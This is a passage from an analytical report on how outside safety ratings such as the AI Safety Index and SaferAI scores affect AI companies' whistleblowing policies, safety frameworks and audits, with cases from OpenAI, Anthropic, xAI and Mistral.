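Whistleblowing policies are the clearest case of companies doing what a rater asked. OpenAI published its policy before the July 2025 Index, and Hardin lists this among the reasons OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. That edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), advised Anthropic to publish a full policy "to match OpenAI's". Anthropic answered in the next survey that it had a private policy and expected to share more soon (Future of Life Institute, 2025). By June 2026 it had published a policy.

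The sequence of events suggests that the rating had some influence, particularly because the advice named a competitor. It does not prove this, since new state laws and campaigners for whistleblowers were also creating pressure for the same change. A published policy also does not guarantee that whistleblowers will be treated better. In 2026, even the leading companies scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that the reporting system works.

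More companies now answer the survey than in 2024. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and said of the higher participation, "It shows that they care". But he has an interest in the Index's success, and answering a questionnaire takes little effort. Companies can also stop answering, as xAI did in 2026. xAI had never received better than a D, so it may have decided that it had little to gain.

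xAI offers the best example of paperwork improving without conduct. TIME reported that its SaferAI score rose from 0% in October 2024 to 18% in July 2025, the largest gain of any company along with Meta's rise from 14% to 22%. In between, xAI had published a draft framework. The Seoul commitments, which set a deadline for publishing one, probably mattered more than the rating. Yet the same month that SaferAI published the higher score, xAI released Grok 4 without the information it had promised. SaferAI had also made its method more detailed, so some of the gain may not reflect the new document at all.

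Some companies reject the standard instead of trying to meet it. Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the Index penalises open models. Its customers can download the models and add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. This is a fair objection to indicators that assume a company controls how people use its models. It does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised at Seoul, because customers cannot write that framework for Mistral.

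Ratings may influence companies less than competitors do. Anthropic says its policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, before either of the main ratings existed. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will now use version 3 of the policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

Anthropic has also begun publishing a list of safety goals and a regular report on the risks of its models, including those it uses only internally. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to them. In July 2026 it wrote in the log that it doubted isolated computer networks, one of its ideas for better security, would be feasible within one or two years.

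Ratings may lag behind changes to companies' safety policies. The changelog in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more between February and July 2026. A rater that reports twice a year will often grade a version the company has already replaced.

### What inside access would add

Outsiders cannot tell whether Google had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it released the model, or who at xAI decided to remove the thresholds and why. An auditor with access to internal records could find out. The most useful records would be planned and actual release dates, the reasons for each delay, the test results available on the day of the decision, and any objections that managers overruled. The auditor would also see delays that a company never announced.

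Depending on its scope, an audit can check whether a company followed its own procedures, whether its safeguards work, or whether it identified the right risks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy limited the company's annual outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that scope could catch the company skipping a required test, but would not catch a threshold set too high and could not object if the company changed a procedure and then followed the new one.

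Version 3 also requires outside experts to review Anthropic's reasoning about risk, with access to a report that has few or no redactions. Williams and Freund explain that this requirement applies only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic considers the published report significantly redacted. Until a review is required, they write, Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic said in February that none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running trials.

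Outside testers may also lack independence. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of the testers who examine their models, and OpenAI must approve what testers publish before a release. A company that chooses and pays its auditor, and can stop it from publishing, may get a more favourable report than its records justify. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about such ties in its survey, so raters can at least give less credit for audits by firms that depend on the company.

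Even a fully independent auditor could examine only decisions that a company has had to make. Mistral's best model was more than a year behind the frontier in August 2026, so an auditor could check whether Mistral tests the models it sells, but not whether it would withhold a model like Mythos from customers who would pay for it.
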